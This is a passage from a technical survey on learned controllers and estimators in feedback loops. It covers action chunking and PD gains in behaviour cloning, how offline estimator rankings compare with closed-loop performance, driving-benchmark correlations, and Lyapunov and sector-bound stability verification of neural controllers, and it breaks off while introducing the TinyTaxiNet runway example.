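A delayed policy still acts on new information at every step, so its success cannot come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues argue that delay helps because an older observation comes from a state that has drifted less from the demonstrations. For plants that neither amplify nor damp a disturbance, they prove that the error of a policy that reacts to the current state can grow as $2^H$, while with chunks or delays of $k$ steps it grows at most as $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $H = 50$ and $k = 10$, the second expression is about 160,000 and the first about $10^{15}$, but even 160,000 is too large to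 serve as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' bound does not grow with the horizon, but it requires a plant that damps disturbances.

Human demonstrations also contain pauses. An operator opening a drawer tends to stop at the handle, and a policy given only the current state cannot infer how long the pause has lasted. On Libero-90, the operator's action was easier to predict from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. On Tool Hang, a fixed observation delay recovered only half of chunking's advantage. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations of many ages and uses all these predictions during a run.

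Even with diffusion, the policies still needed chunks in these tests, as the first column shows. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports even lower success rates for policies that output one action at a time. Over 51 manipulation tasks, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 0.5% of runs, and the best of five modified versions in 9.8%.

### The gains of the low-level controller

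When a policy outputs target positions, the low-level controller determines how its errors affect the arm's motion. The usual choice is *proportional-derivative* (PD) control, which for a joint at angle $q$ applies the torque

$$\tau = K_p\,(a - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

plus a term that compensates for gravity. Here $a$ is the policy's target, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping.

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested how these gains affect behaviour cloning. They recorded demonstrations as torques and converted them into the target positions that would produce nearly the same motion under each pair of gains. The states in the data were then almost identical, and only the recorded actions differed. Across several tasks and robots, the learned policies succeeded most often with low stiffness and high damping. The existing robot datasets they examined appear to come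 mostly from stiff controllers.

Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, supplies a theory for this result. Let $e$ be the joint's distance from the expert's trajectory, $\xi$ the error in the policy's target and $m$ the mass. Subtracting the expert's motion from the learned one gives

$$m\,\ddot e = -K_p\,e - K_d\,\dot e + K_p\,\xi.$$

Stiffness appears twice, because it pulls the joint back and also converts the policy's error into torque. If $\xi$ is white noise of intensity $\sigma^2$, the variance of $e$ settles at

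$$\frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. For a robot with $n$ joints, Seo bounds the probability that the joint error exceeds $r$ at some point in $T$ steps by

$$2n(T+1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2n\,\Gamma\,(\hat L+\varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $\hat L$ is the loss on held-out demonstrations, $\varepsilon$ an allowance for the loss being higher in use, and $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the loop amplifies random action errors. An engineer who compares gains should therefore look at the product of loss and amplification.

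Seo checked this in two simulations. In the first, a single joint received random errors of the same size at every gain. In the second, a network learned to move a can with a robot arm. A run failed if the joint error exceeded a threshold.

| Gains | Single joint: failures | Can task: held-out loss | Can task: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| low stiffness, high damping | 1% | 0.679 | 0% |
| high stiffness, high damping | 26% | 0.382 | 1.3% |
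| low stiffness, low damping | 22% | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| high stiffness, low damping | 75% | 0.270 | 89.3% |

In the can task, the gains with the lowest loss failed most often. One reason is that losses under different gains measure different things. To produce a given torque, a soft controller needs a target further from the current position, so the network must predict larger numbers and makes larger errors. But each unit of error produces less torque. The failure threshold was generous, and even with the best gains the peak joint error averaged 60% of it, so their 0% failure rate does not mean that the arm completed the task. The results are averages over three training seeds.

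The theory assumes that errors are independent from step to step. For a constant error the gains make no difference, because the joint settles where $K_p e = K_p\xi$, so its position is off by exactly the error in the target. The theory also treats $\xi$ as an outside disturbance that does not depend on $e$, so it does not cover the feedback that makes errors grow in the matrix pair.

Soft, well-damped gains may also require longer action chunks. In Seo's single-joint example, the slowest-shrinking part of an error shrinks by 2.6% a step with the gains that suppress random errors best and by 18% with the gains that suppress them worst. All else being equal, Zhang and colleagues' minimum chunk length would be seven to eight times as long with the best gains as with the worst.

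## Ranking robot state estimators offline and in the loop

Engineers usually choose among trained estimators by picking the one with the lowest error on recorded data. In Seo's can task, choosing gains this way would have selected the ones that failed most often. One task is not enough to tell how common such mistakes are, so Raghavan and Singh compared the offline and closed-loop rankings of six estimators under 24 sensing conditions.

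### Six estimators on a figure-of-eight

Their simulated wheeled robot follows a figure-of-eight path. Slip and a biased gyroscope corrupt its wheel measurements, and a second sensor measures the distance and bearing to landmarks at known positions. Ten times a second, the controller steers towards a point on the path 0.8 metres ahead of the estimated position, a method called *pure pursuit*.

The simplest estimator, *dead reckoning* (DR), adds up the wheel measurements and ignores the landmarks. An extended Kalman filter (EKF) uses both. Each of the other four adds a learned correction to DR or the EKF, computed by a recurrent network that is either a GRU or a state-space model (SSM). Raghavan and Singh trained the networks on 200 simulated runs of an expert. The 24 conditions vary the noise in the distance readings, the number of visible landmarks, the gyroscope bias and the length of a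 period without landmarks.

Each estimator went through three tests. *Replay* measures the offline error on a recording that includes landmark measurements. In the *measurement-free rollout*, each estimator starts from its own state at some point in the recording and continues for 20 steps, or two seconds, on wheel measurements alone. The *closed-loop test* measures the root-mean-square distance from the path. The table gives the results under normal sensing, averaged over ten runs.

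| Estimator | Replay position error (m) | Closed-loop tracking error (m) | Divergence fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 1.503 | 1.045 | 0.260 |
| SSM-DR | 0.325 | 0.909 | 0.196 |
| GRU-DR | 0.281 | 0.694 | 0.140 |
| EKF | 0.140 | 0.212 | 0.004 |
| SSM-EKF | 0.121 | 0.199 | 0.000 |
| GRU-EKF | 0.094 | 0.163 | 0.000 |

Both error columns put the estimators in the same order, so replay would have ranked all six correctly here. It would also have greatly overstated the value of the networks built on dead reckoning. On the recording, SSM-DR removes 78% of dead reckoning's error, but in the loop it removes only 13%. For GRU-DR the figures are 81% and 34%. (Raghavan and Singh describe the last column as the fraction of runs that diverged, but with ten runs that would be a multiple of 0.1, so it is probably a fraction of time steps.)

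They attribute the difference to the quality of the estimate given to the network. They did not test why this matters, but a likely reason is that the EKF bases its corrections on landmark geometry, which holds wherever the robot goes. A network that learned to correct dead-reckoning drift on the expert's runs has to extrapolate once its own errors steer the robot away from them.

### How often the offline tests missed the best estimator

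Raghavan and Singh compared rankings with the *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They also counted the conditions in which the estimator with the lowest offline error was not the best in the loop, and measured how much choosing that estimator increased the tracking error. Part of the study used another version of the controller that follows the path on a timetable.

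| Controller | Offline test | Rank correlation | Best estimator missed | Average added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pure pursuit | replay, position | 0.923 | 5 of 24 | 0.5 cm |
| pure pursuit | replay, heading | 0.881 | 19 of 24 | 2.4 cm |
| pure pursuit | 20 steps without landmarks | 0.774 | 18 of 24 | 2.7 cm |
| pure pursuit | 80 steps without landmarks | 0.32 | 24 of 24 | 76 cm |
| timetable | replay, position | 0.853 | 18 of 24 | 3.5 cm |
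| timetable | 20 steps without landmarks | 0.796 | 15 of 24 | 2.2 cm |
| timetable | 20 steps, predictions steer the robot | 0.743 | 20 of 24 | 4.8 cm |

Picking one of the six estimators at random would miss the best one in 20 of 24 conditions on average. By that standard, replayed heading error is almost useless for finding the best estimator, even though its rank correlation is 0.881. That correlation covers all 144 combinations of estimator and condition, so easy comparisons, such as dead reckoning against any EKF, raise it. Within single conditions, replayed position error still ranked the estimators well, with a median correlation of 0.943 and a minimum of 0.657, and it ordered 90% of the pairs correctly.

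The rollouts did poorly mostly because the estimators received no landmark measurements. When they received them at every step, the correlation stayed at 0.90 over 80 steps. Without landmarks, the EKF only does dead reckoning from a better starting point, so a long rollout mainly measures how well each estimator adds up wheel measurements. That matters little for a robot that sees a landmark every few steps.

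Replay had less of an advantage with the timetable controller. It still had the higher correlation, but ranking by the measurement-free rollout identified the best estimator more often, and the selected estimators added less error. In the test in the table's last row, each estimator's prediction also determined the next command, as in real use, but no landmark measurements corrected the prediction. Adding this half of the feedback loop made the ranking worse.

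### Errors of equal size with different effects

To find out why estimators with similar errors lead to different tracking, Raghavan and Singh gave the controller the true position and heading plus a prescribed error at each step. Five error sequences had the same root-mean-square position error, 0.30 metres. A rapidly alternating error led to a tracking error of 0.25 metres, while a displacement that persisted after a sensing outage led to 0.64 metres. A sixth sequence, with a constant heading error and no position error, still produced 0.29 metres of tracking error.

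The steering rule explains most of this pattern. Let $y$ be the robot's sideways distance from a straight path, $d$ the sideways error in its estimated position, $\eta$ the error in its estimated heading in radians, and $L$ the 0.8 metres that the controller looks ahead. For small deviations, with derivatives taken over distance travelled,

$$y'' + \frac{2}{L}\,y' + \frac{2}{L^2}\,y = -\frac{2}{L^2}\,(d + L\eta).$$

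A heading error thus has the same effect as a sideways position error of $L\eta$. A heading error of 10 degrees is equivalent to a sideways error of 0.14 metres, but a position score ignores it. An error along the path does not appear in the equation, so it has no effect on a straight path, yet the position score weights it as heavily as a sideways error.

Timing matters because the robot needs distance to respond. A constant sideways error moves it by the full size of the error. If the error swings back and forth once every $\lambda$ metres, the response shrinks by the factor

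$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\sqrt2\,\pi L/\lambda)^4}},$$

which is 0.99 for a swing every 10 metres and 0.08 for a swing every metre. The robot has barely begun to turn one way when the error tells it to turn the other way.

The straight-path equation does not explain the 0.64-metre tracking error, because it limits the error to the size of the input, 0.30 metres. Some of the excess arises because pure pursuit cuts corners even with exact estimates. Also, a displacement present for only part of a run must exceed 0.30 metres while it lasts to average 0.30 over the whole run, and the equation fails once the displacement approaches the look-ahead distance.

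### When replay is a good guide

The same equation may explain why replayed position error worked as well as it did with pure pursuit. The amplification factor for sideways errors is about 1.09, so a bounded error can push the robot off a straight path by only slightly more than the size of the error. In such a loop, a better estimate nearly always means better tracking. Doyle's LQG loop, by contrast, amplifies a constant offset by a factor of at least 1,010, so two estimators that differ by a few millimetres on a recording could behave very differently in it.

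Replay also benefited from recordings that resembled actual use, with the same kind of path, the same sensors and the same landmark schedule. The estimators also differed widely in quality, which makes ranking easier. When the candidates are nearly equal, the ranking is less reliable, but a wrong choice adds less error, which is why the average added error was only half a centimetre.

Recorded data that match the conditions of use in one respect can still mislead. Raghavan and Singh trained three versions of GRU-EKF on 300 runs each and tested them with slippery wheels, a biased gyroscope, noisy distances, few landmarks and a long outage all at once. The version trained on outages of exactly the lengths used in their evaluation had a tracking error of 2.12 metres, compared with 1.40 metres for the version trained on the original, mostly shorter outages and 1.06 metres for the one trained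 on longer outages.

One simulated robot with three state variables, no camera and a single family of paths cannot show how far these results extend. A bad estimate is also less serious for a wheeled robot like this one, which drives to the wrong place but does not fall over. Raghavan and Singh had logs from real robots too, but those robots had already driven their routes, so the logs could not show how they would have driven with another estimator.

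### Networks that change their own data

Lippi distinguishes three errors that arise when a learned component is part of a control loop. The *closed-loop identification error* arises while the training data is being recorded. The controller that keeps the plant stable reacts to disturbances, so its actions are correlated with the noise, and the network learns part of the noise as if it were the plant's behaviour. The *action error* appears when a network with fixed parameters starts to act and moves the plant away from the recorded states. The *tracking error* occurs when the network keeps learning during use. The best parameters change as the plant moves, and the error is how far the network's parameters lag behind them.

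Slightly wrong parameters cause a steady shift $\Delta x$ in a stable loop. Lippi's theorem about the action error gives the resulting increase in the cost function, which near the target is about $\tfrac12\Delta x^{\top}H\,\Delta x$, where $H$ describes the function's curvature.

The theorem is described as a guarantee of degraded performance, but it is weaker than that. The shift follows from any parameter error, whatever its cause, and the derivation never uses a difference between recorded and deployed states. The theorem therefore describes the effect of a wrong network without explaining why deployment would make a network wrong. Performance may not degrade at all, because Lippi assumes only that $H$ has no negative curvature, and a shift in a flat direction does not degrade performance. The theorem also cannot predict divergence, because the shift is bounded in a stable loop. Lippi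 states that the analysis is local.

Lippi's simulation nevertheless shows divergence. The plant is a joint with one state,

$$x(t+1) = 1.05\,x(t) + 0.15\,x(t)^3 + u(t) + w(t),$$

and a conventional controller with a proportional gain of 0.6 stays active throughout. During recording the joint follows a sine wave of amplitude 0.3, where the cubic term is at most 0.004, well below the noise level of 0.025. A small network learns to compensate for what the controller misses, and then has to follow a much larger movement. In 64 of 100 runs with fixed parameters, the state diverged.

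These runs leave the region that the theorem covers. For a target of zero, the conventional controller alone loses control of the joint beyond about 1.9 radians, where the cubic term exceeds the correction. The cause is a limited region of attraction, as in the finite-escape cases. The task also changed between recording and deployment, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the network's actions from that of commanding a larger movement.

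The reported errors cover only the 36 runs that did not diverge. In those runs, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12 with the fixed network and 0.20 with the conventional controller alone, a 40% reduction that does not account for the runs that diverged. A network that kept learning in small, limited steps reached 0.0044, and a classical adaptive controller without a network reached 0.0062.

### Better predictions and worse control

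The same mismatch occurs in model-based reinforcement learning, where a network learns to predict the plant's next state and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions that earn a high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models trained for a simulated cartpole and 2,400 trained for HalfCheetah. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but the relationship disappeared on data spread over all possible states.

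This agrees with the result for replay. An offline score is more informative when its test data come from states that a good controller visits, because errors in other states rarely matter.

They also showed that a small change to a model can make control much worse. Starting from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, they searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the prediction accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy improved slightly. Because these changes were chosen to lower the reward, the result proves that an accurate model can give poor control, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. However, a planner searches for actions that the model predicts will earn a high reward, which may lead it to states where the model is wrong.

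Lambert and colleagues then weighted the training data by distance from the best trajectory, which helped with small datasets but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. The problem, which they named *objective mismatch*, remains open. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes it as often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes.

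### Automated driving

Research on automated driving has the most paired offline and closed-loop scores, because many planners have run on both kinds of benchmark. NAVSIM, the main offline benchmark, gives a planner a recorded moment and scores the four-second trajectory it proposes. In a closed-loop simulator, the planner keeps driving, and the simulator computes what the planner would observe from wherever the car has gone.

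Older offline scores measured the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the closed-loop scores of seven planners. A perfect predictor would give −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. The seven pairs of values it lists give a correlation of only −0.14.

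NAVSIM instead scores the planned trajectory on collisions, staying on the road and progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop score. The main exception was a very cautious planner, which ranked third offline but fifth on the closed-loop score, which penalises slow driving. Eight planners is a small sample, and the same planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs.

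*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, of 83 planners. A NAVSIM-style score had a linear correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving. The correlation rose to 0.89 when each planner was also tested from starting points up to two metres on either side of the human's path. These starting points test recovery from an error, which a plain recording does not test. The planners ranged from constant-speed rules to trained networks, and such a wide range raises a correlation, just as including dead reckoning does.

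Offline and closed-loop rankings agree less well among leading planners. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a planner that had the highest NAVSIM score in its comparison, 93.7, but scored only 0.349 out of 1 in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. The paper's own planner scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.907 in AlpaSim. However, it was trained in AlpaSim, while planners new to that simulator had to cope with unfamiliar images as well as feedback.

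Recordings also contain information that a car in use would lack. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), planners without cameras came much closer to the performance of a camera-based planner offline than in closed loop, even over the same short time. The car's speed and acceleration at the start of a recording reflect what the human driver was doing, but after the first step in closed loop they reflect only the planner's own decisions.

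Training a planner to raise its offline score can make it drive worse. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a planner to a new vehicle, then trained it further to raise its score on complete four-second trajectories. The offline score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but the success rate over 90 closed-loop events fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. The first part of each plan, about half a second, was about 0.7 m/s too fast. The car executes only that part before it plans again, so it repeats the error each time. If the offset stayed the same as the car sped up, seven plans would add almost 5 m/s. Such an error barely affects the offline score. Making the first part of a human's trajectory 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001.

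This is the same kind of persistent error as the wheeled robot's. Zhu and colleagues removed it by scoring the movement that repeated planning produces, and the success rate rose to 95.2%, with an offline score of 0.785. On NAVSIM data, the original training raised both scores, so the conflict between them depends on the planner and the data. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a larger reversal. After offline training on difficult pedestrian scenes, one model's pedestrian collision rate in the loop rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Training in the loop reduced it to 12.3%.

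The direction of a disturbance matters in driving too. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on simple turns. On NAVSIM, 86% to 95% of the planned turns succeeded, but in closed loop six models passed an average of 36%. The researchers then disturbed the car at the entrance to junctions that the models otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs, but rotating it by 4 degrees towards its sensitive side made the three models tested fail between a fifth and a third of the turns.

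The two disturbances are not equally large, since a car that is 4 degrees off course is 70 centimetres off after 10 metres if nothing corrects it. A further test therefore compared corrections of equal size on 71 failed turns. When it rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, 36 of the turns succeeded. When it rotated the plans by the same angles in random directions, three succeeded.

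## Proving stability with neural networks in the loop

Closed-loop tests can't rule out divergence from starting states that the engineer didn't try. The theorems of Goel and Bartlett and of Dean and colleagues do rule it out, but they cover a whole class of estimation errors at once, so the loop must tolerate the worst error in the class. An engineer who has already trained a network can prove the narrower result that the loop with those weights converges from every state in a given region.

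### A function that falls at every step

The standard tool is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number $V$ to every state $\xi$, much like an energy. $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

$$V(\xi(t+1)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(\xi(t))$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. $V$ then shrinks to zero and takes the state to the target. The condition looks only one step ahead, so checking it requires no long simulations. For $x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)$, the function $V=x^2$ works, because it falls by 19% a step.

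With an estimator in the loop, no function of the plant's state alone can work. Take the plant $x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+u(t)$ with the gain $-0.3$ and an estimator whose error $e=\hat x-x$ halves at every step:

$$x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)-0.3\,e(t),\qquad e(t+1)=0.5\,e(t).$$

If the state is $x=0$ and the estimation error is $e=0.1$, the next state is $-0.03$, so any Lyapunov function of the state alone rises from zero. The function must therefore depend on both the state and the error. Here $V=x^2+e^2$ decreases from every pair except $(0,0)$. With the weaker gain $-0.21$, $V$ increases from $x=10$, $e=-1$, and the weight on $e^2$ must be raised from 1 to at least 2.96. For a linear plant with an exact model, the separation principle guarantees that a suitable weight exists. For a nonlinear plant, the error may depend on the state and the actions, and even an error that dies out can drive the state to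 infinity, so a proof has to treat the state and the error together.

### Training a controller, an estimator and a certificate

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, gave the first such proofs for loops in which both the controller and the estimator are neural networks. Their estimator keeps the form of the Kalman recursion but replaces the gain with a network $\phi$:

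$$\hat x(t+1) = f(\hat x,u)+\phi\big(\hat x,\;y-h(\hat x)\big)-\phi(\hat x,0).$$

Here $f$ is the model of the plant and $h$ the model of the sensor. The last term ensures that an exact estimate stays exact. The controller is another network that takes both the estimate and the raw measurement as inputs, so it can respond differently to two states with the same estimate. For the loops with an estimator, $V$ is mostly a quadratic function of the state and the error, built to be positive for any parameter values, so only the decrease condition needs checking.

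Earlier methods required $V$ to fall everywhere in a chosen box $B$ and then looked for the largest level set of $V$ inside the box. Yang and colleagues require less. For some threshold $\rho$, every state in the box must satisfy one of two conditions:

- $V(\xi)\ge\rho$, or
- $V$ falls by at least the fraction $\kappa$ and the next state is still in the box.

A state in the box with $V<\rho$ then moves to another such state, so the state never leaves this set and $V$ shrinks to zero. This proves that the set is part of the region of attraction. One example is the two-dimensional plant $x(t+1)=x(t)+0.1\,u(t)$ with $u=-x$, $V=\|x\|^2$ and a square box of side 2. The new condition certifies the whole square (area 4), while the old method certifies only the disc inside it (area 3.14). The difference matters more in higher dimensions. On a quadrotor, the old condition failed during training because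 the box always contained states from which $V$ rose.

Training alternates between searching for violations and reducing them. The search starts from random states in the box and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that most increases the violation, returning it to the box if it leaves. The violation measures how far $V$ falls short of the required decrease and how far the next state lands outside the box, and it counts only where $V<\rho$. Training then adjusts the controller, the estimator and $V$ together to reduce the violations found so far. Further loss terms enlarge the certified set, keep the weights small and encourage accurate predictions by the estimator. Without the accuracy term, the estimator easily became unstable during training.

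The search might miss some violations, so finding no more of them is not a proof. A separate program then has to check every state in the box.

### Bounding a network over a box

The verification program has to bound the output of a network over infinitely many inputs. A controller with one neuron shows how:

$$u = 0.5-0.5\max(0,\,x+1).$$

On the plant $x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+u(t)$, this is the rule $u=-0.5x$ down to $x=-1$, below which the neuron switches off and the action stays at 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that the state moves towards zero from every $x$ between $-2$ and $-0.5$. We need the change in one step,

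$$g(x)=0.2\,x+0.5-0.5\max(0,\,x+1),$$

to be positive. Its true minimum is 0.1, at $x=-2$.

*Interval bound propagation* passes the range of $x$ through the network one operation at a time. The neuron's input lies between $-1$ and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The term $0.2x$ is at least $-0.4$. Adding the worst cases gives $g\ge-0.4+0.5-0.25=-0.15$. This bound is too loose for a proof because it uses $x=-2$ in one term and $x=-0.5$ in the other.

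*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of $x$. On this range, the neuron's output lies on or below the straight line between its end values, $(x+2)/3$. Therefore

$$g(x)\ge 0.2\,x+0.5-\frac{x+2}{6}=\frac{x+5}{30},$$

which is at least 0.1 on the whole range. (The state must not overshoot zero by too much either, but interval bounds are enough to show that.)

We can also cut the range at $x=-1$. Interval bounds then give $g\ge0.1$ on the left and $g\ge0.05$ on the right, which completes the proof without linear bounds. *Branch and bound* automates this by splitting every box whose bounds are too loose, until it has proved the property on all the pieces or found a violation. The program that Yang and colleagues used, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks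 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it placed first.

States near the target are the hardest to verify, because $V$ barely falls there. In the example, interval bounds on the range from $-h$ to 0 give $g\ge-0.2h$, which is negative however small $h$ is. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) therefore leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target. Its proof can show that the state gets close to the target, but not that it converges.

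### The pendulum, the quadrotor and the cost of dimension

In one test, a controller balanced a pendulum upright while measuring only its angle. Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of $mgl$, the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal arm, so it could hold the arm still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Beyond that, the controller had to catch the arm while it was moving. Earlier work on the pendulum had allowed $8.15\,mgl$ and measured the full state. The box covered angles up to 72 degrees from upright and errors in the estimated angle of up to 18 degrees, and verification took 94 seconds.

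They also verified a planar quadrotor that must hold a constant height using a six-beam lidar. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, later trained new networks for the same plants. They train on the bounds that the verifier computes instead of correcting individual violating states. They also split difficult boxes of states during training and give the final boxes to the verifier. The table compares the volume of the certified region and the verification time, and the dimension it lists includes the estimation errors.

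| Plant and measurements | Dimension | Volume, Yang | Volume, Shi | Time, Yang | Time, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state, large torque | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, full state, large torque | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

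Shi and colleagues list a torque limit of $mgl/3$ and a volume of 6.26 for the angle-only pendulum. That volume can't belong to the box that Yang and colleagues give for that limit, because the box has a volume of only 2.5. It probably comes from their easier version, which has a limit of $1.36\,mgl$ and a larger box.

In many dimensions, a modest increase in each direction can produce a large increase in volume. In the lidar case, the newer region has 164 times the volume of the older one, which is equivalent to stretching it by a factor of only 1.9 in each of the eight directions. Even the newer region fills just 0.1% of its box.

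The computation needed for verification grows quickly with dimension. To verify the networks of Shi and colleagues, α,β-CROWN examined 134,000 boxes for the angle-only pendulum, 154 million for the quadrotor with full state and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar, whose controller and estimator have only eight neurons per layer. Some of this growth may be unavoidable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a Lyapunov function made of flat pieces, the kind a ReLU network computes, is co-NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would imply P = NP.

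### Since 2025

Most later work has gone back to controllers that measure the full state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train on states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarge the box to include the paths of runs that converge. Their certified region for a cartpole is about 330 times as large as the previous best, or 4.3 times in each direction. But they work in continuous time, where the decrease condition multiplies the slope of $V$ by the plant's velocity, and products are hard to bound tightly. The strength of their evidence falls as the dimension rises:

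- For the cartpole, with four states, they proved convergence to a small set around the target in 21 hours.
- For a planar quadrotor with six, they proved in 58 hours only that the state never leaves a certain set.
- For a full quadrotor with twelve, they simulated more than a million runs, all of which converged, although longer searches often still found states that violated the condition.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, certified a controller for a ten-state quadrotor using a different property, contraction. A loop is *contracting* in a region if the distance between neighbouring trajectories there shrinks exponentially, which is close to incremental input-to-state stability without the disturbance term. Training and certification took under 11 minutes in total. The certified region is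 a box that extends 10 metres in each direction and allows tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

Part of the gain came from rewriting the formula, because equal expressions can have different interval bounds. In the paper's example, one form gave a range from $-5.75$ to 1.5 and the other from $-5$ to 0, and only the second proves contraction. However, the proof does not show that trajectories stay in the region, and in simulation some left it and came back. The proof also ignores motor limits.

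For loops with full measurements, the largest dimension at which some property has been proven has risen from two to ten. Among the complete stability proofs here that include an estimator, the largest system is still the lidar quadrotor, with eight dimensions.

### Replacing each neuron with a sector

A cheaper approach forgets the exact shape of each neuron. A function $\varphi$ lies in the *sector* $[\alpha,\beta]$ if its graph lies between the lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or

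$$(\varphi(\nu)-\alpha\nu)(\beta\nu-\varphi(\nu))\ge0.$$

The activation function tanh lies in the sector $[0,1]$. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that this sector is often too coarse. If the input stays between $-\bar\nu$ and $\bar\nu$, the lower slope rises from 0 to $\tanh(\bar\nu)/\bar\nu$, which is 0.48 for $\bar\nu=2$.

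Suppose the loop is $x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bw(t)$, where $w=\varphi(Cx)$ collects the outputs of the neurons, all with the same sector. Take $V=x^{\top}Px$. Multiplying each neuron's sector inequality by a non-negative number and adding the results to the change in $V$ can only increase it. If the sum is still negative, $V$ must fall. In matrix form, this requires

$$\begin{pmatrix}A^{\top}PA-P & A^{\top}PB\\ B^{\top}PA & B^{\top}PB\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2\alpha\beta\,C^{\top}\Lambda C & (\alpha+\beta)\,C^{\top}\Lambda\\ (\alpha+\beta)\,\Lambda C & -2\Lambda\end{pmatrix}\prec0,$$

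where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the multipliers and $\prec0$ means negative definite. This is a *linear matrix inequality*. The unknowns $P$ and $\Lambda$ enter linearly, so standard convex solvers can find them or show that none exist.

For the plant $x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)+u(t)$ with $u=-0.5\tanh(x)$, the sector $[0,1]$ cannot prove stability, because it includes the case where the neuron's output is always zero and the unstable plant runs uncontrolled. With the sector for $|x|\le2$, the values $P=1$ and $\Lambda=0.5$ satisfy the inequality, so every trajectory that starts in that range converges to the origin. The method works for ranges up to $|x|\approx2.46$, which is also where the loop stops converging.

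The sector-bound method becomes conservative with more neurons. For example, the controller $u=-0.5\tanh(x)$ can be written with two neurons as $u=-1.5\tanh(x)+\tanh(x)$. The sector bounds let the two neurons vary independently, although they always have the same output. The worst case pairs the lowest slope for one with the highest slope for the other, so the method can prove convergence only within about $|x|<0.89$. Bound propagation also treats the neurons separately at first, but splitting the boxes can make the resulting error arbitrarily small.

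A sector proof therefore covers every network whose neurons fit the sectors, and a failed proof does not show that the loop is unstable. A proof by branch and bound concerns one network, can come close to the true region, and handles nonlinear plants directly. Its computation grows with the volume to be covered, while the matrix inequality in a sector proof grows with the number of states and neurons. The sector approach therefore suits large linear plants and small networks. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021) extends it to controllers with a memory, which can take over the estimator's job. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) bounds slopes instead, to compare pairs of inputs, which makes its results somewhat more conservative. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control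 of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) combines the two approaches, using interval bounds to find each neuron's input range and hence its sector.

### An aircraft on a runway

None of these proofs includes a camera. The best-studied case that does is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A small network called TinyTaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$. The steering angle is then $-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta$. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

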